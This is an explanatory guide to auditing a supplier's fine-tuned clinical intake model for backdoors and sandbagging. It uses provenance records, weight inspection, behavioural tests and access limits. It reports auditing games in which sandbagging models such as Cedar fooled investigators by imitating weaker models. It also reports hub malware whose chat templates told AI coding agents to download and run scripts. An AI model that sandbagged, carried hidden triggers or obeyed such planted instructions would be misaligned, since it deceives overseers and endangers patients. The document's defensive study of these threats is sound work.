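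In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and it declared the other sandbagger, Cedar, the only model fit to deploy. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. One of the harmless models was the team's own trusted reference with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected this model to be more capable, so it found the model's ordinary failures suspicious.

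In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether they then did much better on the rest of the test. Cedar improved sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one harmless model, which brought its total to two correct out of five. But it changed its mind about the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. The team had run out of time to train that model on a hacking challenge. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

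Some harmless models also improved with this training, one by 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models on the task itself as a precaution. The clinic shouldn't assume this training would remove a backdoor. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that backdoored models often resist further safety training.

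Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate an error rate, but an earlier trial with simpler models suggests that the blue team's success depended heavily on how hard the red team tried. In that trial, the red team made little effort, and the blue team raised no false alarms, identified one of the two sandbagging models and was moderately suspicious of the other. A clinic that has practised only on easy examples may be overconfident about its ability to judge a supplier's model from transcripts.

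### Turning a guess into a test

On AuditBench, an investigator with a good black-box tool did almost as well as one with an introspection adapter, so a describer doesn't replace conversation with the model. It is mainly useful for suggesting topics to test. Suppose the intake model recommends one company's painkiller in 30% of interviews about back pain, and 2% of patients have back pain. In 500 ordinary test interviews, about ten would concern back pain and three would contain the recommendation. A reader could easily mistake those three for normal advice. If a describer mentions back pain, the clinic can write 500 interviews about it and expect 150 to contain the recommendation.

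Most guesses will be wrong, so the clinic needs a procedure for rejecting them. It could write 50 interviews for each of ten guesses and run them on the supplier's model and on an honest intake model. It should also write similar interviews without the suspected feature, for example about knee pain if the guess is back pain. If the models differ on back pain but not on knee pain, the clinic has learned something about when the bias appears. With ten guesses and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one wrong guess will appear confirmed. The clinic should therefore repeat any test that gives a positive result, using new interviews.

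Activation matching can also help a clinic decide what to ask a describer. If it ranks interviews about bereavement near the top, the clinic can ask the describer yes-or-no questions about how the model treats grieving patients. Haselhorst and colleagues outline an automated version of this exchange but haven't tested it. A language model reads the ranking, guesses a trigger, and writes some prompts that should set it off and some similar ones that should not. It then uses the suspect model's answers and the new scores to revise its guess.

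Finding the trigger is still the hard part. A describer may report that the model leaves out allergies but not when it does so. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation, in which the auditor knows the bad action and looks for what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods, which use the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

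### When the results disagree

If behavioural tests show harm after a clean weight inspection, the clinic should believe the behavioural tests. It should check that staff graded the summaries correctly, and run the same interviews on the base model to see whether fine-tuning caused the fault. But a model that repeatedly leaves out allergies is unsafe either way. The clinic should also count the clean verdict as a miss and rely less on the tool for other models from that supplier.

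The opposite disagreement, in which the tool flags the model but the behavioural tests find nothing, is harder to settle. Suppose the tool's miss and false-alarm rates are both 10%, so a flag raises the probability that the model is harmful from 2% to 15.5%. If the clinic's behavioural tests would miss half of harmful fine-tunes, whether or not the tool had flagged them, a clean result lowers that probability to 8.4%. That is still about four times the probability before the audit, so the clean tests don't cancel the flag.

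The blue team faced this kind of conflict over Cedar. Cedar's answers looked innocent, but classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations gave it high scores across many tests. The team was wrong not to act on these scores, although the classifiers couldn't always be trusted, since they also reacted to a harmless model's double negatives. The team resolved the conflict only by training Cedar on a correct answer, because a sandbagging model and a genuinely weak one were likely to respond differently to that training.

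If a detector flagged the adapter, the clinic could train an honest adapter with the same rank and settings and see whether the detector flags that too. If a describer made a specific claim, the clinic could test it with varied wording and in other languages, since the cipher models complied with harmful requests only in cipher, which plain English tests would never have used. The clinic should decide in advance how much time to spend on these tests. If the time runs out and the flag is still unexplained, the safest choice is to reject the model, though this will sometimes be unfair to an honest supplier.

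## What can the origin of a fine-tune prove?

The clinic can also ask for records of where the intake model came from. Some records show only who released a file. Others show how someone made it, which can narrow down what the supplier could have done to the weights. None shows that the model is harmless, but they can change how much assurance a clean verdict gives.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. If the clinic records an adapter's hash during the inspection and checks it before each use, which is called pinning, it knows that it is running the file it inspected. The hash doesn't identify who made the file. It also gives little protection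 if the clinic copies it from the download page, since anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature adds an identity. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check what the signer signed. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works in four steps:

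1. A program computes the hash of each file in the model's folder, such as the weights, the settings and the tokeniser.
2. It writes a list of the files and their hashes.
3. It signs the whole list with the private key.
4. The recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the public key.

The recipient still needs to know whose key it is. Sigstore lets people sign with an account they already have, such as an email address. It issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the account, and it records each signing in a public log. Whoever checks the signature has to specify the account they expect, because otherwise a valid signature from an impostor's own account would pass.

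A valid signature therefore shows that someone in control of a particular identity released exactly these files. A supplier who planted a backdoor can sign the adapter as easily as an honest supplier can. The signature also doesn't verify the supplier's claims. If the settings file names the wrong base model, the signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

Model signing is usable in 2026 but still young. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them to Kaggle, Google's model and data hub. The page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that makes these signatures, lists it as alpha software. Users also have to check signatures themselves before they run a model,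 although Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that does this automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used server platform. A missing signature is not yet strong evidence against the clinic's supplier, because an honest supplier may not have adopted the tools.

### Incidents on public hubs

Several recent incidents show which of these checks would have helped. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In two of them, a program for taking over Windows computers was attached to the end of the model file. An update then changed their chat templates, the small scripts that format each prompt, so that the models' replies contained a command to unpack the program. The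 other three had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

A describer or detector would have found nothing wrong with these files, because neither the attached program nor the template is part of the weight difference. A signature would not have helped, since the attackers owned the accounts and could have signed the files. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies downloaded before 26 November contained the program but not the instruction that activated it, so a pinned hash would have caught the update but not the program. Checking everything in the file besides the weights would have worked. The clinic can avoid much of the problem by taking only the matrices B and A from the supplier's adapter and using the template and tokeniser from its own copy of the base.

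Hashes did help trace the files afterwards. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, another hub. The file's hash matched one in Düzgün's report, so the journalists could identify it without downloading it.

An attacker can also impersonate a trusted publisher. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a copy of an OpenAI release that had a nearly identical description page and a script that installed data-stealing software. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number. A signature check would have exposed the copy if OpenAI had signed the original and users had checked for OpenAI's signature rather than any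 valid one.

Fetching a model by the right name can still return the wrong model. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that when a Hugging Face account disappears, someone else can sometimes register its name. Software that fetches models by name will then download whatever the new owner has put there. The team demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and on Google's it gained access to the environment that hosted the model, SecurityWeek reported. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts, according to SC Media. A pinned hash or a signature tied to the original developer's email address would have stopped the substitution, but checking the account name alone would not have.

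Attackers can also compromise the hub itself. In July 2026, attackers using an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reported that the company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. If a developer signs a model before uploading it, users don't have to rely on the hub to know whether anyone has changed the file.

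### Attestations of how a file was made

Hashes and signatures apply to a finished file. A build attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced the file. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2. It sets three levels for the systems that build software from source code.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
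|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the file was made | Honest mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform that produces and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates each run and keeps its signing keys out of users' reach | Tampering during the build |

For a fine-tune, the build is the training run. A training provider could state that it ran script S on a base with hash b and data with hash d, and that the run produced an adapter with hash a. If the supplier changed even one number in the adapter before sending it to the clinic, the adapter's hash would no longer be a. The clinic could therefore download the file from the supplier and check its hash to confirm that the supplier had not edited the weights after training.

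SLSA was written for software, and it leaves two gaps when applied to training. First, the user of a platform controls the steps that run on it. If the supplier wrote the training script, the script could alter the weights at the end, and even a level 3 attestation would only record accurately which script ran. Second, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing further inputs, so data downloaded during the run might be missing from the list. The clinic should therefore insist on the provider's standard script and a hash of the complete data.

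An attack on TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, shows that a harmful file can carry a correct attestation. On 11 May 2026, attackers got their code into the project's release process and published malicious versions of 42 packages. All carried valid attestations that named the right project and process, because that process had produced them. Some reports described these attestations as level 3. SLSA (2026) disputes this because the platform did not isolate its runs as level 3 requires, and argues that this isolation would have blocked the attackers' route. It accepts that no rule about attestations can help once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted process.

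The specification also does not address the clinic's main worry, a producer who intends to do harm. At most, it can force that producer's code into public view, and only if the software is open source. A fine-tune has no readable source code in that sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data, which suppliers often keep private.

### Retraining from the declared data

If the supplier hands over its data, the clinic or someone it trusts can repeat the training. This takes little computing for an adapter. Suppose the base has 8 billion parameters and the data are 20,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data takes about 6 × 8 billion × 20 million, or roughly 10¹⁸ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 80 minutes.

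The result is hard to compare with the supplier's file. Computers round after each addition, and graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Training repeats such sums a huge number of times, and each step builds on the last, so two honest runs can end with slightly different weights, which have completely different hashes.

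One solution is to use identical hardware and software and force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training. Another is to allow a tolerance. The clinic could repeat the training several times, measure how much its own versions of ΔW differ, and check whether the supplier's version falls within that range. A dishonest supplier might still hide a small change within the tolerance.

The tolerance is useful only if every run starts from the same random seed, because differences between seeds can hide the effect of poisoned data, as they did in Lelle's experiments. If the supplier may declare any seed after training, it can try many and keep the one that suits it.

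*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. One method requires the trainer to commit to a random seed beforehand in a way the verifier can check. Another relies on a model's tendency to temporarily overfit to examples it has just seen. If the trainer used a dialogue when it claims to have, the model should predict that dialogue unusually well shortly afterwards. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures catch a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks from earlier research on proving that training took place.

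The overfitting test is best at confirming that the supplier used the data it declared. The clinic is more worried about a few hundred slanted dialogues that the supplier did not declare, and it can't test for dialogues it has never seen. Repeating the training on the declared data does detect them, because the extra dialogues would have produced different weights.

For a large model, a verifier could repeat only part of the run. Suppose the trainer saves the weights at 50 points and commits to a hash of each before learning which stretches the verifier will choose. If undeclared data affected 5 of the 50 stretches, repeating 10 at random would include at least one affected stretch about 69% of the time, for a fifth of the computation. If the data affected only one stretch, the chance would be 20%. The verifier should always include the last stretch and check that it leads to the delivered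 file, because the end of the run is the easiest place for a supplier to edit the weights. For an adapter that takes 80 minutes to train, repeating the whole run makes more sense.

If the clinic has the data and has trained its own adapter, it may not need the comparison, because it can use that adapter and discard the supplier's file. Small differences between training runs then matter much less, because the clinic tests and uses its own version. SLSA recommends a similar arrangement for software: independent parties build a program from its source code and publish their own copies, so that a fault in the original build does not reach the people who use those copies. The clinic could still use a comparison to check whether the supplier had been honest about the data.

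Secrecy is a larger obstacle than computing cost. SLSA notes that owners of closed-source software often refuse to give independent builders their code, and suppliers may be just as protective of their data. A trusted provider is the natural compromise because it can train on the data and sign a record without showing the data to the clinic. Standards for such records are still early. Google (2025) plans to extend model signing to datasets, and Sharif has proposed an internet standard that would link training data, model and outputs in one cryptographic chain. The proposal notes that Sigstore's signatures do not cover where the training data came from.

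### How provenance changes the value of a clean verdict

Provenance can lower the clinic's initial suspicion, because a supplier that signs under a traceable name has more to lose if the model turns out to be harmful. It can also lower the miss rate that the clinic should assume, if it shows that the supplier never touched the weights.

The table compares the two effects at an assumed false-alarm rate of 10%. It uses illustrative miss rates for harmful fine-tunes of 90% when the supplier can prepare the weights and 30% when the supplier controls only the data.

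| What the clinic can verify | Suspicion before | Assumed miss rate | Suspicion after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| A traceable supplier signed the file | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| A trusted provider trained it on the supplier's data | 2% | 30% | 0.68% |
| Both | 1% | 30% | 0.34% |

A signature makes the clinic less suspicious, but the inspection adds no further assurance, because a supplier who can edit the weights can sign them afterwards. Training by a trusted provider leaves the starting suspicion unchanged but makes the inspection informative. For a clinic that has to choose where to put its effort, a record of the training run therefore helps a weight inspection more than a signature on the finished file does.

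The record also makes published error rates more relevant. If the provider used the same kind of base model, rank and training script as the researchers who measured those rates, the clinic's adapter resembles their test models in everything except the training data.

### Harmful data in an honest training run

Training data alone can make a model harmful. The cipher models described earlier imitate an attack through a provider's own fine-tuning service, and one of Lelle's backdoors needed only 15 poisoned examples. An attestation of such a training run would be correct in every detail, and anyone who repeated the training on the same data would reproduce the harmful behaviour.

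Someone could read the data but could easily miss a small number of bad examples. Suppose 15 of the clinic's 20,000 dialogues were poisoned and a reviewer read 500 at random. The sample would have only about a 32% chance of including at least one of the 15, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. At three minutes each, reading all 20,000 would take 1,000 hours. A program could search them much faster, but only for problems specified in advance, such as dialogues in which the patient mentions an allergy and the summary does not.

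Provenance is still useful here because it ties the supplier to its data. If doctors later discover that the model leaves out allergies, and the provider has kept the dataset whose hash is in the record, investigators can find out whether the examples taught it to do so. According to SLSA, signed records should deter people who face legal or financial risk. They would be less likely to deter a supplier who expects to disappear, or one whose examples would pass for honest mistakes.

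### What a buyer should ask for

Under SLSA's guidance, organisations that buy software should prefer vendors who can back their claims about the build with credible evidence, put the requirement in the contract, or require certification by a trusted third party. SLSA presents its levels partly as a way to measure progress toward the Secure Software Development Framework, the US government's guidance for software producers. Under SLSA, a file's level does not cover the components that went into it, so a buyer has to check those separately. The clinic therefore needs a separate hash and signature for the base model, however good the adapter's record is.

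A small clinic can't check every record itself. SLSA allows a trusted verifier to examine all the attestations for a file and publish one signed summary, which others can check instead. The clinic could ask its audit firm for such a summary, and its contract with the supplier could require:

- the exact hashes of the base model and the adapter
- a signature from a named company on every file
- a training record signed by the provider, with the script, the seed and a hash of the complete data
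- storage of the data with the provider, so that investigators can examine it after an incident
- a new record and a new inspection for every update

The last requirement is easy to overlook, because a supplier may describe an update as a small correction. The updated file has a new hash, and neither the old training record nor the old clean verdict applies to it.

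## How should the checks be combined, and what limits the damage if all are wrong?

The clinic can use training records, weight inspections and behavioural tests, each of which can miss a harmful fine-tune. The benefit of combining them depends on how often they miss the same models.

For two tests, A and B, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose tests A and B each miss 10% of harmful fine-tunes. If they fail independently, then out of 1,000 harmful fine-tunes, A misses 100 and B misses 10 of those, so together they miss 1%. But if 80 of the 1,000 evade both tests by design, each test misses only 20 of the other 920, and probably no more than one of those gets past both. Together the tests then miss about 8%.

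The checks have to be independent among harmful fine-tunes. Two good checks will tend to agree across a mix of harmful and harmless models because both respond to harm, and that agreement is not a problem.

The table starts from a 2% suspicion and assumes that each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless fine-tunes, independently of the others.

| Tests, all with clean verdicts | Harmful fine-tunes that pass | Harmless fine-tunes that pass | Suspicion afterwards |
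|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 90% | 0.23% |
| Two, independent misses | 1% | 81% | 0.025% |
| Two, and 8% evade both | about 8% | 81% | 0.20% |
| Ten, and 8% evade all ten | about 8% | 35% | 0.47% |

When 8% of dishonest suppliers evade both tests, the second test barely lowers suspicion of a model that passes, but it raises the share of honest suppliers who get flagged from 10% to 19%. With ten tests, a model that passes them all is more suspect than one that passed a single test, because the extra tests flag many more honest suppliers but hardly any more dishonest ones.

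A less accurate test can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the clinic already has a test that misses 10%. If a second test misses only 5%, but the first test also misses those same models, the two together miss 5%. If the second test instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, the two together miss 3%.

### Evidence that separate safeguards fail together

Software engineers faced the same question with N-version programming. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had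 to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. But this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. Students shared failures across the two universities as well as within each one. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who work separately still go wrong in the same places.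 In a weight audit, a faint bias or a rare trigger could similarly be hard for every tool to detect.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* when they repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

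*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of a similar problem when AI models build, defend and test the same software. It cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If the clinic had one language model write the test interviews, grade the summaries and read the describer's answers, that model's blind spots would affect all three jobs. Having a nurse grade some of the summaries would help.

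In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses among seven AI safety techniques. They listed seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a model hiding its aims during training, and judged which techniques each would affect. Three techniques that are easy to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same standard training process. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way.

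These are judgments rather than measurements, and they concern training models, not auditing them, so they can't supply a joint miss rate for the clinic. But Dung and Mai give a useful way to look for one, which is to ask what each safeguard depends on and whether another depends on it too. They also show that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

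### Which audit checks share a cause of failure?

The ratings in this table are judgments based on how the checks work and on the experiments described earlier.

| Pair of checks | What could defeat both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two describers trained on similar test models | A kind of fault that neither has trained on | High |
| A describer and a detector | Weights that the supplier prepared for inspection | High if the supplier prepared, moderate otherwise |
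| A describer and tests chosen only from its report | A fault the describer did not report | High |
| A weight inspection and independently written behavioural tests | A rare trigger that leaves only a faint trace in the weights | Moderate |
| A training record and behavioural tests | Poisoned data whose effect seldom appears | Moderate |
| Any check and limits on the model's access | A supplier who also installs the software and sets the limits | Low if the clinic sets them |

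Two small experiments described earlier suggest that weight inspections and behavioural tests complement each other. Lelle's weight statistic flagged the poisoned adapters that trial prefixes had missed. Plain questions worked as well as before on the models that Merrill and Medley had prepared to resist an introspection adapter. Neither experiment involved a supplier trying to pass both kinds of check.

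If both tests are public, such a supplier can defeat them, even if they are dissimilar, by submitting only a version that passes both. OWASP, a community that publishes software security guidance, describes a scenario in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* in which an attacker fine-tunes an insurance model to score well on safety benchmarks while it still responds to hidden triggers. The clinic should therefore keep some of its test interviews private, and their writers should not start from a published list.

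Checks that compare the fine-tune with the base model can also all miss faults that are already in the base. Fixed requirements, such as "the summary must include every stated allergy", don't have this weakness because the staff can apply them to the fine-tune alone.

The best way to estimate a joint miss rate is to run every check on the same harmful test models and count how many pass them all. If none of 300 models passes, the joint rate could still be as high as 1%. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test models. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments can't establish that versions of a program fail independently when the failure rates are extremely low, and that the arguments for simply assuming independence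 are too weak. The clinic should be suspicious of any very small joint miss rate calculated by multiplying the checks' individual miss rates.

### An audit of the clinic's fine-tune, step by step

Before the audit, the clinic has to decide how much harm the model could do. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written for US healthcare organisations, uses four levels of impact. A tool has medium impact if people review all its outputs and catch its errors, and high impact if it substantially influences important clinical decisions. The clinic should treat an intake assistant as high-impact unless someone asks about allergies again, because even a doctor who reads every summary can't see from it that an allergy is missing.

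The audit then has six steps.

| Step | What triggers escalation | What a clean result permits | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provenance | No traceable supplier, a wrong hash, or a training record that contradicts the file | Loading this exact file on an isolated machine | Hashes, signer, training record, contract |
| 2. Form of delivery | A full model instead of the agreed adapter, a mismatch with the base, or unexplained extra files | Choosing the miss rates that apply to this supplier | Base, rank, changed matrices, who could edit the weights |
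| 3. Weight screen | A score over the threshold, or an alarming claim that recurs often enough under the rule | The full set of planned behavioural tests | Tool versions, decision rule, every score and answer |
| 4. Behavioural tests | A missing allergy, or a bias that reappears in new interviews | A decision about limited release | Interviews, outputs, graders, pass counts |
| 5. Deeper examination | A confirmed fault, or a flag still unexplained when time runs out | A return to the decision, with the flag explained | Explanations tested, hours spent, results |
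| 6. Decision | An expected loss above the clinic's limit | Release with stated access until a stated date | Approver, remaining suspicion, access, expiry date |

The provenance check comes first because it takes little effort and affects how much the clinic can rely on the later steps. US agencies, including the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for all third-party datasets, according to JD Supra's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance*. The clinic can ask for the same evidence about the dialogues used to train its model. A missing record should not always end the audit, but the clinic should then assume a higher miss rate at the weight screen.

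The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, recommends file formats that cannot execute code on loading. It also advises organisations to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. The clinic can start its registry entry at step 2, before anyone opens the file for inspection. If the supplier promised an adapter but sent a complete model, the clinic should ask for the adapter instead of changing the audit to fit the complete model.

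At step 3, a clean result should never reduce the number of behavioural tests, because the screen may have missed a fault that those tests would find. The screen is mainly useful for adding tests when it flags something. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that the effectiveness of AI security tools can be hard to verify and that users should assess it themselves. For the clinic, that means trying the screen beforehand on honest and slanted intake adapters.

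The describer should guide only some of the tests in step 4. If the clinic can run 1,000 interviews, it could write 600 before anyone reads the describer's report and use the other 400 to follow up leads in the report. If there are no leads, the 400 can cover other languages, unusual symptoms and patients who change their answers halfway through. Without the 600 fixed interviews, a fault that the describer missed would probably go undetected in the behavioural tests too.

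Step 5 covers the slower methods from earlier sections, such as training a trusted model to imitate the suspect model, searching for memorised triggers, and retraining from the declared data. The clinic should use them if an earlier step raised an alarm, and may also use them if the model would have unusually broad access. The time limit for explaining a flag, which could be 40 hours of work, applies here too.

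Whoever chose the supplier should not make the final decision. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks for a written threat model, test results, an incident plan and a signed approval before a system goes live. The clinic should add an estimate of how much suspicion remains, so the approver does not have to infer it from a list of passed tests.

Suppose nothing in the audit triggers escalation, and the supplier both trained the adapter and signed it under a traceable name. The earlier figures for such a supplier put the clinic's initial suspicion that the adapter is harmful at 1%. A clean result from a weight screen that misses 90% of harmful fine-tunes leaves it at about 1%.

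The behavioural tests also find nothing. If they miss half of the harmful fine-tunes that pass the weight screen, and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, the probability that the adapter is harmful falls to 0.56%. The miss rate should be measured on harmful fine-tunes that passed the screen, because they may be harder to catch than harmful fine-tunes in general. If a trusted provider had trained the adapter and the screen missed only 30% of harmful fine-tunes, the same results would have lowered the probability to 0.19%.

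### Limiting what a harmful model can do

Neither figure is zero, so the clinic also has to consider what would happen if every check had missed the fault. A simple measure is

expected loss = probability that the model is harmful × loss if it is

Testing reduces the probability of deploying a harmful model, and access controls reduce the loss if one is deployed. Suppose a harmful model with broad access to the clinic's systems could cost $5 million, mostly through the theft or corruption of patient records, while one that can only write draft summaries might cost $250,000. The clinic can also pay for a deeper examination, which misses 60% of the harmful fine-tunes that have passed every other check and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

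| What the clinic does | Probability | Loss if harmful | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives broad access | 0.56% | $5 million | $28,000 |
| Examines further, then gives broad access | 0.37% | $5 million | $19,000 |
| Restricts access without further examination | 0.56% | $250,000 | $1,400 |
| Does both | 0.37% | $250,000 | $930 |

Restricting access helps far more here because it divides the loss by 20, while the examination divides the probability by only 1.5. To match that on its own, the examination would have to miss no more than about 4.5% of the remaining harmful fine-tunes.

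Restricting access also reduces the expected loss when the probability estimate is wrong. If the supplier had prepared for every check, the suspicion would still be about 1%. The expected loss would be $50,000 with broad access and $2,500 with restricted access, still a twentyfold difference.

Another test is the better choice when the harm comes through the model's ordinary work. Once the model can only write drafts, cutting off more systems hardly reduces the remaining $250,000 loss, which comes from bad summaries. A test that halves the probability of bad summaries helps more. The clinic can also take some work away from the model. If a fixed form collects allergy information and sends it straight to the doctor, a backdoor that omits allergies from the summary can do much less damage.

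**Least privilege** means giving the model only the access its job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions to too many functions, too many permissions, and too much freedom to act without approval. The intake model needs the patient's answers and a place to save a draft summary. It doesn't need to search other patients' records, send email or change a prescription. A doctor should approve each summary before it enters the record. The database should enforce these limits itself, because a harmful model can ignore instructions in its prompt.

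OWASP (2026) raised excessive agency from sixth to third in its latest list of risks, which draws on thousands of real incidents. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("Super Intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI) describes one planned version for organisations that adapt and use language-model assistants. The project had so far published an outline only for predictive AI, so the clinic can't yet rely on a finished NIST checklist.

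**Isolation** keeps the model away from passwords, access keys and networks it doesn't need. The clinic can run it on a server that accepts interviews from one program, returns text to that program, and can't open other connections. The program should display the text and never execute it, so a hidden command like those in the November malware incident wouldn't run. The Health Sector Coordinating Council compares an AI agent with excessive permissions in a health-record system to a compromised insider.

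**Staged release** limits how many patients a fault can affect before someone discovers it. The council suggests starting with pilot users, then moving to one department, then wider use. Suppose the model seriously distorts one summary in 500 and the clinic takes ten days to notice. The expected number of patients affected would be about four at 200 interviews a day, but 0.4 in a pilot with 20 interviews a day. A pilot gives less protection against a backdoor, because the backdoor's trigger may not appear until after the full release.

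**Logging** lets the clinic find other victims after it discovers one. Each entry should include the interview, the summary, the doctor's corrections and the hash of the adapter. The logs need their own protection because they contain private conversations, and the model must not be able to change them. If the clinic also runs a monitor derived from the weights, it can store the alerts in the same place. OWASP notes that logging and rate limits can't prevent a harmful action but can reduce the damage.

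**Rollback** means returning to an earlier working arrangement. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends first slowing the system down, then restricting its inputs and outputs, then reducing what it can do, and finally shutting it off, with a plan for continuing patient care at every stage. For the clinic, the last resort may be a paper questionnaire, and staff should practise using it. Removing an adapter is easy, but the summaries it wrote remain in patients' records. The hashes in the log show which summaries a doctor needs to check.

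Any of these controls can fail if it is poorly configured. The council warns that vendors' updates may reset security settings to their defaults, so the clinic should check the settings after every update. The clinic should also set the limits itself, because a dishonest model supplier that also configured the server could weaken the controls meant to contain its model.

### Do more layers make the clinic safer?

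Layered safeguards cost money and may make people careless. Knight and Leveson report that advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable, since the vote would correct its errors. Some even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. A doctor who hears that the intake model passed six checks might likewise stop reading its summaries closely, which would weaken one of the clinic's best safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers of defence but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

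Safeguards don't have to fail independently to be useful. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, single programs failed on an average of 387 of a million inputs, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. But the vote mostly removed unusual errors. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because groups in which two or more programs shared the same mistake still failed. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, but they did not reject it.

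For the clinic, the objection is strongest against adding more tests of the same kind. A third describer trained on similar models would take time, raise more false alarms and probably miss the same faults. The objection is weaker against a check that depends on something different, and weakest against limits on access, which work even when nobody suspects the model. To guard against carelessness, the clinic could occasionally include a summary with a deliberate omission in a practice session and see whether the doctors notice.

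Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on what the clinic has already done. In the example above, the deeper examination lowers the expected loss by about $9,000 if the model has broad access, but by less than $500 if access is restricted. An examination that costs $5,000 in staff time is therefore worth doing only if the model has broad access. A clinic that assigns a higher dollar cost to patient injuries might decide to both restrict access and do the examination.
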